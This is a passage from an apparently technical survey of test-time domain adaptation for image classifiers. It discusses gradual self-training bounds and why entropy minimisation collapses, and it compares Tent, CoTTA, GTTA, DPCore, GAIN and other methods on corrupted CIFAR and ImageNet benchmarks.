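Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The source images had rotations of 0 to 5 degrees, and the target images 55 to 60 degrees. Another 42,000 unlabelled images covered the angles between, in 21 windows of 2,000. The second dataset consisted of American high-school portraits in date order, which the model had to classify by gender. It had 2,000 source images from 1905 onwards, 14,000 intermediate images and 2,000 target images from around 1970. Both tests used a small convolutional network,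 and these figures are accuracies on the target:

| Method | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third row is the most useful comparison, because that method used the same unlabelled images as gradual self-training but ignored their order. Gradual self-training did about 50 percentage points better on the digits. Its advantage on the portraits was smaller, though the mix of classes there changes over time, which the theory doesn't allow for.

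Halving the windows to 1,000 images, which doubled the number of steps, did not reduce accuracy. It was 90.4% on the digits and 83.8% on the portraits, so the error did not show the exponential growth in the bound. Accuracy did fall when the target was further away. With a later portrait target and 20,000 intermediate images, gradual self-training reached only 60.6%, compared with 56.5% for self-training on the target alone.

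A separate set of runs tested the two ingredients, starting from a source model trained without regularisation:

| Version of gradual self-training | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation and hard labels | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| Hard labels, no regularisation | 45.8% | 76.5% |
| Regularisation, soft labels | 44.1% | 80.1% |

Both ingredients made a large difference on the digits. Regularisation still mattered with more data. In another digit test, the gap between networks trained with and without it was 37 points with 2,000 images per domain and 32 points with 20,000. The regularised networks used both dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and batch normalisation, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

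Kumar and colleagues also replaced the intermediate rotations with mixtures of barely rotated and strongly rotated digits, raising the share of strongly rotated ones step by step. Gradual self-training then reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the 33.0% for training on the target alone. The benefit of gradual self-training therefore depends on intermediate images, and a stream that mixes clear and densely fogged photographs in changing proportions has none.

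### Later bounds

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential growth with linear growth. For *T* steps with *n* images each, their bound on the target error is

$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

where ε<sub>0</sub> is the source error, Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains, and the *O* symbols hide constants and logarithms. The product *T*Δ is the length of the path from source to target. The term *T*/√*n* adds up the estimation errors from each round of labelling, while the last term falls because more steps bring more data.

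This newer bound is compatible with the doubling example because it can use a distance that averages over images. Kumar and colleagues use the furthest that any image moves, which is the same whether few images move or many. In the doubling example, the average distance grows as more lorries cross the threshold, and the error grows with it.

Up to constants, the linear bound for gradual self-training is no better than the bound for not adapting at all. A lemma in the same paper shows that any fixed classifier's error differs between two domains by at most a constant times the distance between them. The unadapted source model's error on the target is therefore at most ε<sub>0</sub> plus a constant times the direct distance from source to target, and that distance is never more than *T*Δ. The older bound is looser, but it covers cases where the source model and direct self-training both fail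 completely.

Wang, Li and Zhao also varied the number of steps between a fixed source and target on four datasets, including the rotating digits and the portraits. As the number of steps grew, the target error first fell and then rose. The bound has the same general shape, but the hidden constants determine where its minimum lies.

Later papers build on the path-length idea. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to design artificial intermediate domains. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) extends the bound to networks that process graphs. *Pave Your Own Path* (2025) adds a penalty for intermediate graphs that lie only approximately on the shortest path.

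### The tracking trade-off

Gradual self-training finishes learning each domain before moving on. An online method usually takes one small step per batch, so it trails behind a moving target. A model with a single parameter θ shows what determines the delay. Let *u* be the ideal value of the parameter, which moves by *v* per step, and suppose each batch gives a reading of *u* with random noise ξ of mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The model moves a fraction *h* of the way towards the reading:

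$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + h\,(u_t + \xi_t - \theta_t)$$

The error *e* = *u* − θ then follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-h)\,e_t + v - h\,\xi_t$$

The average error settles at *v*/*h*, which is the lag. The variance *V* settles where *V* = (1 − *h*)²*V* + *h*²*s*², which gives *V* = *hs*²/(2 − *h*). If the ideal value jumps by *J*, an average error of *J*(1 − *h*)<sup>*k*</sup> remains after *k* updates. A larger *h* therefore shortens the lag and speeds up recovery from jumps, but it also increases the variance.

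With *v* = 0.01 and *s* = 1, the mean squared error *v*²/*h*² + *hs*²/(2 − *h*) is smallest at *h* ≈ 0.072:

| *h* | Lag | Standard deviation from noise | Root-mean-square error | Updates until a unit jump falls below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 230 |
| 0.072 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 7 |

If the ideal value in the same model stays still and then jumps by 1 every 100 updates, it covers the same distance as it does under drift. The best *h* rises to about 0.095, and the mean squared error is 0.105, nearly twice the 0.057 for drift, even with the best learning rate for each.

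CoTTA's teacher follows the student by the same rule with *h* = 0.001, so it lags a steadily moving student by about 1,000 updates.

The analogy fails because errors in pseudo-labels don't average to zero. In the scalar model, readings pull the parameter towards the right value on average, however far away it is. Pseudo-labels come from the model being adapted, so they partly repeat its mistakes. If they reproduce a fraction *c* of the current error, each update removes a fraction *h*(1 − *c*) of that error instead of *h*. With *c* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.072, the lag grows from 0.14 to 1.4, and the error after a unit jump takes 319 updates to fall below 0.1 instead of 31. At *c* = 1 the model never recovers, and above 1 the error grows exponentially.

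In the cluster example, *c* depends on the size of the error. Under the rule that uses the middle of the gap, *c* is 0 while the threshold lies between the clusters and 1 once it cuts into one of them. This creates a sharp limit on both drift and jumps, which the scalar model lacks. If the threshold moves only a fraction *h* of the way at each step, its lag *v*/*h* must stay below the margin. With a margin of 1 and *v* = 0.01, the threshold eventually fails to keep up with the clusters if *h* is below 0.01, however smooth the drift.

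Self-training can also do harm when the distribution doesn't change. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which one round nearly doubles the loss, although they prove that in this setting the loss grows at most linearly over repeated rounds. Entropy minimisation is similarly biased towards the model's existing predictions, as *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) proves for two classes. Averaging over more batches reduces random noise but can't remove this kind of bias.

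### Why entropy minimisation first helps and then fails

In an appendix to *RDumb*, Press and colleagues reproduced both the improvement and the collapse in a model small enough to plot. The data are two-dimensional, with one Gaussian cloud per class. The shift rotates the clouds slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. The model is a batch-norm layer followed by logistic regression, and Tent adjusts only the layer's two scales. Changing the ratio of the scales tilts the class boundary, which a single scale can't do.

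With moderate noise, Tent turned the boundary to a direction with high accuracy and kept it there. With stronger noise, it turned the boundary past the accurate direction to one with low entropy and low accuracy. Entropy falls when points lie far from the boundary, and strong noise spreads points widely in a direction that has little to do with their class. The model can therefore become very confident by separating points according to their noise instead of their class.

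The distribution stayed fixed and every update used all 300,000 points, so this collapse didn't come from a jump, a drift or small, noisy batches. The toy model also predicts that the adapted weights keep growing. Press and colleagues found this growth in a ResNet-50, but it became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. They conclude that penalising large weights is not enough to prevent collapse.

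Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, looked for the corresponding process in full-size networks. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates on each of many corrupted ImageNet datasets and tracked the embeddings, the lists of numbers the network computes for each image just before its final layer. They measured how tightly the embeddings clustered, and also the shift distance, which is how far the cluster centres lay from the average embeddings of clean images in each class.

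The embeddings became more tightly clustered in over 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and after it began to fall. While accuracy was rising, the clusters stayed close to the clean class averages, and tighter clustering went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). Later the clusters moved away from those averages, and a larger increase in shift distance went with a larger loss of accuracy (−0.79). Tent doesn't retrain the final layer, which remains fitted to embeddings near their original positions. These correlations don't prove that the movement causes the loss, but they fit the toy model, in which entropy can keep falling after adaptation stops helping.

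Another experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with the idea that adaptation needs mostly correct pseudo-labels. The researchers took images with moderate Gaussian noise, removed those that the source model had classified correctly, and adapted the model on the rest. Accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.5%, compared with 12.4% with all the images. It rose by 7.9% even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's ten most likely answers.

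All the labels were wrong at the start, though some may have become right as the model adapted. Even so, training on wrong predictions can evidently change the shared scales and shifts in useful ways, perhaps because it still moves the features of similar images closer together. The single-feature classifier leaves out this effect, since wrong labels there can only misplace the threshold.

### How far the theory applies to Tent and CoTTA

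Gradual self-training, as Kumar and colleagues ran it, differs from both methods in most of its details:

| | Gradual self-training | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Hard labels from the previous classifier | Entropy of the current predictions | Soft labels from the averaged teacher |
| Training on each image | 10 passes (digits) or 20 (portraits) | One gradient step | One gradient step |
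| Order of the data | Arranged in windows along a known path | As it arrives | As it arrives |
| Scoring | On the target, after adaptation | On every batch, before its update | On every batch, before its update |

How errors are scored matters most after a jump, because the main experiments on gradual self-training don't count errors made along the way. The training schedule also matters, because the theorems require the model to fit the new labels, and a single gradient step doesn't achieve that. The error bounds for gradual self-training cover only two classes, and the older bound covers only linear classifiers.

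The usual sequence of 15 corruptions doesn't meet the closeness assumption either. Gaussian noise is not an intermediate step toward fog, so adapting to it doesn't prepare the model for fog the way adapting to a 30-degree rotation prepares it for 60 degrees. A sequence that raises the severity of one corruption in small steps fits the theory much better, at least until it switches to the next type.

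The accounts of collapse use Tent's actual loss, but over much longer runs on one fixed distribution. The toy model ran for 60,000 updates and the ResNet-50 for 50,000, whereas a 75,000-image ImageNet-C stream at batch size 64 takes about 1,170. Neither account directly covers CoTTA, whose student stops updating when its predictions match the teacher's.

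## Experiments with sudden changes between corruptions

Most published comparisons of Tent and CoTTA use the abrupt sequence that Wang and colleagues introduced with CoTTA. This sequence runs through the 15 corruptions at severity 5 in a fixed order, from Gaussian noise to JPEG compression, under the continual protocol.

On CIFAR, batches of 200 give 50 updates per corruption and 750 over the whole stream. On the 75,000-image version of ImageNet-C, batches of 64 give about 1,170 updates over the whole stream.

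### Results on the standard sequence

Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2022), in *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time*, put results for all three datasets side by side. The source models are a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10-C, a ResNeXt-29 for CIFAR-100-C and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. These are average error rates, so lower is better:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
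|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% | 82.0% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 20.4% | 35.4% | 68.6% |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| AdaContrast | 18.5% | 33.4% | 65.5% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 32.5% | 62.7% |
| GTTA, one update per batch | 17.2% | 30.4% | 60.3% |
| GTTA, four updates per batch | 15.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The CIFAR figures for batch-norm re-estimation, Tent and CoTTA match the original ones to the decimal for every corruption, so they are not independent confirmation.

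CoTTA beats batch-norm re-estimation on all three datasets. Tent performs about as well as re-estimation on CIFAR-10-C, far worse on CIFAR-100-C and clearly better on ImageNet-C. The claim that Tent fails under continual change is therefore too broad, even for this one type of stream.

On ImageNet-C, Tent and CoTTA have almost the same average error. Tent has the lower error on each of the first seven corruptions (71.6% on average, against 76.3% for CoTTA), and CoTTA has the lower error on each of the last eight (50.8%, against 54.8% for Tent). Tent would therefore have had the lower overall average if the stream had ended after the seventh corruption, zoom blur, and a longer stream might have favoured CoTTA. The pattern is consistent with CoTTA's slowly updated teacher, which gains little from the first few corruptions but keeps improving as the student's updates accumulate.

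AdaContrast trains on refined pseudo-labels and adds contrastive learning, which teaches the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. It beats batch-norm re-estimation but trails CoTTA on all three datasets. It also starts slowly. On CIFAR-10-C, its error on Gaussian noise is 29.1%, slightly worse than the 28.1% of batch-norm re-estimation, but its error on JPEG compression is 20.0%, compared with 27.3% for batch-norm re-estimation.

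GTTA, the method that Marsden and colleagues propose, tries to make the jump itself smaller. It blends a source image *x<sub>s</sub>* with a test image *x<sub>t</sub>*,

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\lambda)\,x_s + \lambda\,x_t, \qquad \lambda = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

and trains on the blend with the source image's true label. It then trains on the more confident pseudo-labels for the test images. The blends lie part of the way towards the new corruption, so they can play the role of the missing intermediate domain without adding wrong labels. Even with one update per batch, GTTA has a lower error than CoTTA on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. But it needs source images during deployment, which rules it out wherever privacy or storage limits were the reason for adapting at test time.

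### How Tent collapses on CIFAR-100-C

Tent's average of 60.9% on CIFAR-100-C hides a steady decline. The table gives error rates at selected points of the sequence:

| Position and corruption | Source model | Batch-norm re-estimation | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 42.1% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| 3, impulse noise | 39.4% | 42.7% | 41.7% | 39.7% |
| 4, defocus blur | 29.3% | 27.6% | 37.9% | 26.9% |
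| 6, motion blur | 30.8% | 29.7% | 48.3% | 27.9% |
| 8, snow | 39.5% | 34.9% | 58.4% | 32.8% |
| 11, brightness | 29.5% | 26.5% | 70.4% | 24.7% |
| 12, contrast | 55.1% | 30.3% | 82.3% | 26.9% |
| 15, JPEG compression | 41.2% | 41.2% | 90.4% | 33.5% |

Tent is the best of the four on Gaussian noise. It still beats batch-norm re-estimation on the other two kinds of noise, but falls 10 points behind it on the first blur corruption. From motion blur onwards, Tent does worse than the unadapted source model on every corruption. On the last one, after only 750 updates, Tent classifies fewer than one in ten images correctly.

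The brightness results show most clearly that Tent did not recover when the images became easier. Batch-norm re-estimation has its lowest error of the whole sequence on brightness, yet Tent's error barely drops from the 71.1% it had on fog. When Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of normalisation parameters on hard pseudo-labels instead of entropy, the error also climbed, though more slowly, and reached 64.5% on JPEG compression.

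CoTTA outperforms batch-norm re-estimation on all 15 corruptions. Wang and colleagues write that its advantage grows over time. The advantage averaged 2.5 points over the first five corruptions, 2.0 over the next five and 4.1 over the last five, so the increase came late. Some of that increase may reflect which corruptions came last.

### Separating the jump from accumulated updates

The decline could come from the repeated jumps between corruptions or from the updates that the model carries across them. Comparing the per-domain reset protocol with the continual protocol helps to separate the two. Each corruption starts suddenly under both protocols, but the model carries over weights from earlier corruptions only under the continual one. Any difference in error on the same images therefore comes from those weights.

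The CIFAR-10-C results of Wang and colleagues allow this comparison for Tent:

| Corruption | Error with resets | Error without resets | Effect of earlier updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (2nd) | 23.5% | 20.6% | 2.9 points better |
| Impulse noise (3rd) | 33.0% | 28.6% | 4.4 points better |
| Defocus blur (4th) | 12.0% | 14.4% | 2.4 points worse |
| Brightness (11th) | 7.9% | 12.2% | 4.3 points worse |
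| Contrast (12th) | 12.1% | 20.3% | 8.2 points worse |
| JPEG compression (15th) | 24.2% | 24.9% | 0.7 points worse |

Tent's updates on Gaussian noise help with the next two corruptions, which are also noise, but combined with the updates from impulse noise, they hurt on defocus blur. The penalty peaks at contrast and has almost disappeared by JPEG compression, whereas error accumulation alone should make it grow along the sequence. On CIFAR-10-C, the mismatch between corruptions therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of updates. The near-continuous decline on CIFAR-100-C looks much more like error accumulation.

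Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran several methods under both protocols. They used the same three architectures but batches of 64, and chose each method's settings on Gaussian noise. Their figures are accuracies, so higher is better. Each cell gives the accuracy with resets, then without:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
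|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 79.0% | 63.9% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 79.8% → 80.9% | 68.3% → 66.3% | 43.8% → 37.1% |
| CoTTA | 80.7% → 83.5% | 64.4% → 67.9% | 38.9% → 33.6% |
| EATA | 81.5% → 82.1% | 68.7% → 68.2% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| SAR | 82.0% → 82.0% | 68.4% → 67.4% | 45.9% → 40.5% |

EATA learns only from selected samples and penalises movement away from the source weights. SAR also selects samples, and looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the entropy. Batch-norm re-estimation has one result per dataset because resets cannot affect it.

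Tent doesn't collapse on CIFAR-100-C in this benchmark. Without resets, its error is 33.7% (66.3% accuracy), compared with 60.9% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The unadapted ResNeXt-29 performs the same in both studies. Tent makes about 2,350 updates here instead of 750 because the batches are smaller, so more updates alone cannot explain the collapse in the earlier experiment. The different batch size and tuning must account for most of the gap, and a lower learning rate is the most likely cause.

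CoTTA does better on both CIFAR datasets when it is not reset between corruptions. On CIFAR-100-C, its lead over batch-norm re-estimation grows from half a point with resets to four points without them. This is expected because its teacher changes slowly. With the usual averaging factor of 0.999, the teacher moves only about 15% of the way to a stationary student in the 157 updates of one corruption, and each reset discards that progress.

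On ImageNet-C, however, CoTTA loses 5.3 points without resets, which the slow teacher doesn't explain. Tuning on Gaussian noise may partly explain the loss, because it favors settings that adapt well to one corruption from a fresh start. Without resets, Tent is ahead of CoTTA here, but the two nearly tie in the results of Marsden and colleagues. Tent's accuracy is about 37% in both studies, while CoTTA's is 37.3% in theirs and 33.6% here.

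A model can also collapse without having adapted to earlier corruptions. Yu and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16, a transformer without batch normalisation, on ImageNet-C, starting each corruption from the source weights. CoTTA's accuracy on snow was 2.9%, compared with 15.8% for the source model, and Tent's accuracy on frost was 20.0%, compared with 26.6% for the source model. Resetting at each switch would not have prevented either failure, because each occurred within a single corruption.

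### Corruption order and recovery after a switch

Adapting to noise prepares Tent for more noise, so the order of the corruptions should matter. Maharana and colleagues make the related objection that methods can benefit from the standard sequence's fixed and predictable order.

Wang and colleagues ran the ImageNet-C corruptions in ten different orders. The average error was 72.1% for batch-norm re-estimation, 66.5% for Tent and 63.0% for CoTTA. CoTTA's results had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the orders, so the choice of order can easily shift its score by more than the 0.1-point gap between CoTTA and Tent that Marsden and colleagues reported from a single order.

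The two studies differ in more than the order of the corruptions. Order cannot affect batch-norm re-estimation, yet its error is 72.1% in the ten-order study and 68.6% in the single-order one. Comparing each method with batch-norm re-estimation in the same study removes some of this discrepancy. Tent lowers the error by 5.6 points over the ten orders and by 6.0 points in the single order, while CoTTA lowers it by 9.1 and 5.9 points. The ten-order result is the better guide to how the two methods compare on ImageNet-C, and it favours CoTTA.

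The 15 per-corruption averages mostly measure how well the model does once it has settled, and are much less informative about recovery in the first batches after a switch. Each CIFAR corruption lasts for 50 batches, so the first batch contributes only 2% of the average for that corruption. An error 20 points higher on that batch than on the others would raise the average by 0.4 points, yet a car leaving a tunnel might depend on the predictions for that batch. Plotting error against the number of batches since the last switch would show the recovery directly.

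Early mistakes affect the average error more when each corruption lasts for fewer batches. If each corruption lasted for five batches, the same bad first batch would add four points to that average.

### Frequent and irregular switching

The standard sequence shows each corruption for the same length of time. Continual Dynamic Change, a setting introduced in 2025 with a method called DPCore, is less regular. According to Maharana and colleagues, its corruptions can return several times, last for different lengths of time and follow one another unpredictably.

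The benchmark draws the domain probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates probabilities that sum to one. A parameter δ controls how uneven these probabilities are. Small values of δ give long, stable stretches much like the standard sequence. At δ = 1 the stream mixes structure with randomness, and at δ = 10 it switches domains very often.

Frequent switching between corruptions makes three difficulties worse, according to Maharana and colleagues. The corruption may change before the model has adapted to it, frequent updates keep overwriting what the model learned earlier, and what it learns from one corruption can harm its predictions on another. When the switches are very frequent, some batches also contain images from more than one corruption. Batch-norm re-estimation then normalises snowy and noisy images with a single mean and variance that suit neither.

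When each corruption lasts only a short time, Tent's updates may just undo what it learned from the previous one, because it adapts quickly. CoTTA's teacher model changes slowly, so it can only provide an average solution for the recent corruptions.

DPCore freezes the source model and learns prompts instead of adapting its weights. These prompts are small sets of extra inputs that a transformer processes together with the image. According to Maharana and colleagues, DPCore keeps a collection of prompts, chosen to cover the range of inputs while leaving out unreliable samples, and replaces outdated or unreliable prompts as new data arrive. Learning a prompt for snow therefore need not overwrite the one for fog, and DPCore can reuse what it learned earlier when a corruption returns. It does need a small amount of information from the source data.

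In *Not Every Correction Helps*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 60.1% accuracy for DPCore on the standard ImageNet-C sequence with a ViT-B/16, compared with 44.2% for the source model and 45.2% for CoTTA. DPCore also required more computation. They counted an average of 7.9 backward passes for DPCore and one for CoTTA.

### Frozen models that learn from past test data

The same paper introduces GAIN, which trains no weights or prompts. GAIN keeps summary statistics of the features that the frozen model computed for earlier test images. It uses these statistics to compute a correction to each new prediction, then determines how much of the correction to apply.

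For each class *k*, GAIN estimates where that class's features now lie:

$$m_k = \frac{\kappa_0 c_k + \sum_i \omega_{ik} z_i}{\kappa_0 + \sum_i \omega_{ik}}$$

Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is the source classifier's weight vector for class *k*, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the features of past image *i*, and ω<sub>ik</sub> is that image's weight for class *k*. The weight is larger when GAIN gives the class a high probability and the source model supports GAIN's predicted class. Zhang and colleagues set κ<sub>0</sub> to 3, so once the past images of a class have a total weight of 27, the source model contributes 10% of the estimate. GAIN can keep running totals instead of the images.

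The distances from a new image's features to these class centres, together with estimates of spread and class frequency, give a second set of class probabilities. Call it *q̂*, and call the source model's probabilities *s*. GAIN blends the two:

$$p_k \propto s_k^{\,1-\lambda}\,\hat{q}_k^{\,\lambda}$$

GAIN chooses λ separately for each image, where λ = 0 keeps the source prediction and λ = 1 replaces it with the history-based prediction.

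Zhang and colleagues also derive when replacing the source prediction would help. Let *q* be the ideal class probabilities given the image and the past stream. The average improvement in logarithmic loss from a full replacement is

$$\Delta = D(q \,\|\, s) - D(q \,\|\, \hat{q}), \qquad D(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_k a_k \log\frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

The history helps only if its estimate is closer to the ideal probabilities than the source prediction is. Suppose the ideal probability that a foggy image shows a lorry is 80%, and the source model says 60%, which gives *D*(*q*‖*s*) = 0.092. Two possible histories then have opposite effects:

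| History | Estimated probability of lorry | *D*(*q*‖*q̂*) | Improvement Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly similar foggy images | 75% | 0.007 | +0.085 |
| Mostly images from an unrelated corruption | 40% | 0.335 | −0.243 |

Estimates based on past images can be wrong because the distribution has since changed, because there were too few images, or because earlier predictions assigned images to the wrong classes. The ideal probabilities are unknown during deployment, so GAIN has to estimate Δ. It recalculates the history-based probabilities with an allowance for uncertainty about each class centre, and uses the result to judge the proposed correction. The allowance is large for classes supported by few past images.

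This check works better when evidence is scarce than when it is outdated. The judge uses the same class centres as the proposal, so if many images have placed a centre where it no longer fits, both will be wrong in the same way. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the estimated gain as an expectation under their model, not a lower bound on the real gain.

An ablation on the standard ImageNet-C sequence shows how much the decision matters. These are accuracies:

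| Rule for using the history | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignore it (λ = 0) | 44.2% |
| Always replace the source prediction (λ = 1) | 58.6% |
| Always use half the correction (λ = 0.5) | 59.7% |
| Choose λ from the source model's entropy | 58.9% |
| Choose λ from the estimated gain | 61.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from using the history, even when the method relies on it completely. On this stream, past data from other corruptions evidently helped far more often than they hurt. Choosing λ well adds 3.3 points over full replacement.

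Under Continual Dynamic Change, GAIN's accuracy was 61.8%, almost identical to its 61.9% on the standard sequence. This may be because the formula for the class centres does not discount old images, so the centres describe the whole stream rather than the latest corruption. Irregular switching changes the order in which images enter the average but has much less effect on its final value. The lack of discounting could become a weakness if conditions changed permanently after a long stable period.

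### Results up to 2026

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues puts several recent methods on one ViT-B/16 source model, with severity 5 corruptions, batches of 64 and no resets. The accuracies are averages over the standard ImageNet-C sequence:

| Method | Updates the model or prompts by gradient steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | No | 44.2% |
| CoTTA (2022) | Yes | 45.2% |
| Tent (2020) | Yes | 49.0% |
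| NEO (2026) | No | 56.0% |
| DOTA (2025) | No | 57.2% |
| DPCore (2025) | Yes | 60.1% |
| REM (2025) | Yes | 60.8% |
| GAIN (2026) | No | 61.9% |

NEO re-centres the frozen model's features, and DOTA predicts directly from its running estimate of the feature distribution. REM minimises a modified form of entropy. GAIN has the highest average, but it leads REM by only 1.1 points, and GAIN's developers ran the comparison.

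The frozen methods do relatively badly on glass blur. GAIN reaches 44.1%, DOTA 38.0% and NEO 35.6%, compared with 51.0% for REM. Perhaps the blur damages the features so much that reinterpreting them can't recover the missing information, and the network has to learn to compute better ones.

Accuracies from different studies of "ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C" are not directly comparable. Before adaptation, the source model scores 44.2% here and 31.6% in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, a larger gap than the one between most of the adaptation methods. Despite the lower starting accuracy in that benchmark, EATA reached 64.8% with resets at each corruption, higher than any of the 2026 figures without resets.

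On CIFAR-10-C, the survey by Maharana and colleagues lists an error of 16.2% for CoTTA with a WideResNet-28. With the same network, PSMT, which updates only selected parts of the teacher, has an error of 14.8%, and RMT, which combines an averaged teacher with replayed source data, reaches 13.9%. Continual-MAE has the lowest error in the survey's table, 12.6%, but it uses a larger vision transformer, so the method and the source model both contribute to the gain.

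## Experiments with gradually changing corruptions

In the standard sequence, every corruption appears at full strength. In the gradual sequence from the CoTTA paper, each corruption grows stronger and then weaker, so the model adapts to mild corruption before severe corruption.

### The severity ramp

In this stream, each corruption goes through nine stages, with the severity changing as follows:

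$$1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 5 \to 4 \to 3 \to 2 \to 1$$

The next corruption then starts at severity 1, so the type changes only when both corruptions are mild.

Severity changes in steps: the distribution stays fixed throughout each stage, then severity moves by one level between two batches. On CIFAR, each stage contains 10,000 images, or 50 batches of 200. The changes are smaller than in the abrupt sequence and the stages are the same length, but there are nine times as many stages. The CIFAR stream therefore grows to 1.35 million images, and the number of updates rises from 750 to 6,750. On ImageNet-C, with 5,000 images per stage and batches of 64, the stream has 675,000 images and about 10,500 updates.

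Wang and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10-C with the WideResNet-28, using ten random orders of the corruptions. The average error rate over the whole stream was 24.8% for the source model, 13.7% for batch-norm re-estimation, 30.7% for Tent and 10.4% for CoTTA. Tent collapsed, doing worse than the unadapted source model.

As noted earlier, such averages can't show whether the gradual build-up helped CoTTA, because most of the stream is below severity 5.

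### Error at severity 5

Marsden and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also measuring the error on the severity 5 stages alone. These stages contain the same kind of images as the abrupt sequence, so the error rates are directly comparable. The source models and batch sizes are the same in both streams. Each cell gives the error in the abrupt sequence, then in the gradual one:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
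|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% | 82.0% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 20.4% | 35.4% | 68.6% |
| Tent | 20.7% → 25.1% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 62.6% → 58.9% |
| AdaContrast | 18.5% → 15.8% | 33.4% → 35.9% | 65.5% → 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% → 14.2% | 32.5% → 28.3% | 62.7% → 43.1% |

The first two rows have one figure per dataset because neither method keeps information from earlier batches. CoTTA does better in the gradual stream on all three datasets, and its error on ImageNet-C falls by almost 20 points. Tent does worse on both CIFAR datasets and somewhat better on ImageNet-C. AdaContrast, unlike Tent, does worse on ImageNet-C, where its error rises by 7 points.

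If the overall averages that Marsden and colleagues report weight all nine stages equally, subtracting the severity 5 stage gives the average error on severities 1 to 4. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error on these milder images is about 74.7%, almost the same as its 75.9% at severity 5. Batch-norm re-estimation has an error of 29.2% on the same milder images. Tent has evidently damaged the model so badly that easier images hardly reduce its error.

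On ImageNet-C, Tent beats batch-norm re-estimation by 9.7 points at severity 5 but by only about 1 point on the milder images. Tent could therefore look very good or barely useful in the same experiment, depending on which stages are counted. CoTTA is clearly ahead in both cases, with about 38% error on the milder images, compared with 46% for batch-norm re-estimation.

### Why the two CIFAR-10-C results differ

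Marsden and colleagues report an average error of 20.4% for Tent over the whole gradual CIFAR-10-C stream, which is lower than the source model's error. Wang and colleagues report 30.7%, which would mean that Tent collapsed. The two papers' results for CoTTA are much closer, at 10.9% and 10.4% respectively.

Both studies use a WideResNet-28 and batches of 200. Both report 13.7% for batch-norm re-estimation, so they probably used the same images and source model. However, Wang and colleagues averaged over ten random orders of the corruptions, while Marsden and colleagues used a single order.

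The order of the corruptions is the most likely explanation, since Tent carries its mistakes from one corruption to the next and can amplify them over 6,750 updates. A few orders in which Tent failed early could considerably raise the average over all ten. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.2 points for CoTTA but give no spread for Tent, so this explanation remains a guess.

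### Smoothness, exposure and length

The ramp makes the steps smaller, lets the model adapt to milder versions of a corruption before severity 5, and makes the stream nine times as long. Because all three change together, the results are not enough to conclude that CoTTA benefits from smooth change and Tent doesn't.

Extra updates on a corruption could by themselves help CoTTA's teacher, which changes slowly. When severity 5 begins, the teacher has had no updates on that corruption in the abrupt ImageNet-C sequence, but about 312 in the ramp. With the usual averaging factor of 0.999, 312 updates would move the teacher 27% of the way towards a stationary student. The four earlier stages would provide these updates even if their severities came in random order.

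Every stage of CIFAR-10-C shows the same 10,000 photographs with different corruption. By the first severity 5 stage, the model has already trained on each photograph four times. Some of the improvement could also come from this repeated training on the same photographs, which a moving camera wouldn't provide.

*Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) found that Tent outperformed CoTTA in short experiments with carefully tuned settings, but CoTTA did better in longer ones. For both methods, forgetting increased roughly in proportion to the length of the stream.

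The 20-pass experiments by Sójka and colleagues, described earlier, give a rough idea of how much a longer stream alone could reduce error. On ImageNet-C, always at severity 5, CoTTA's average error was 47.2%, compared with 62.7% when Marsden and colleagues ran a single pass with the same architecture and batch size. Batch-norm re-estimation had an error of 68.6% in both studies, so the images were probably equally hard. Most of an improvement that seems to come from gradual change can therefore come from a longer stream.

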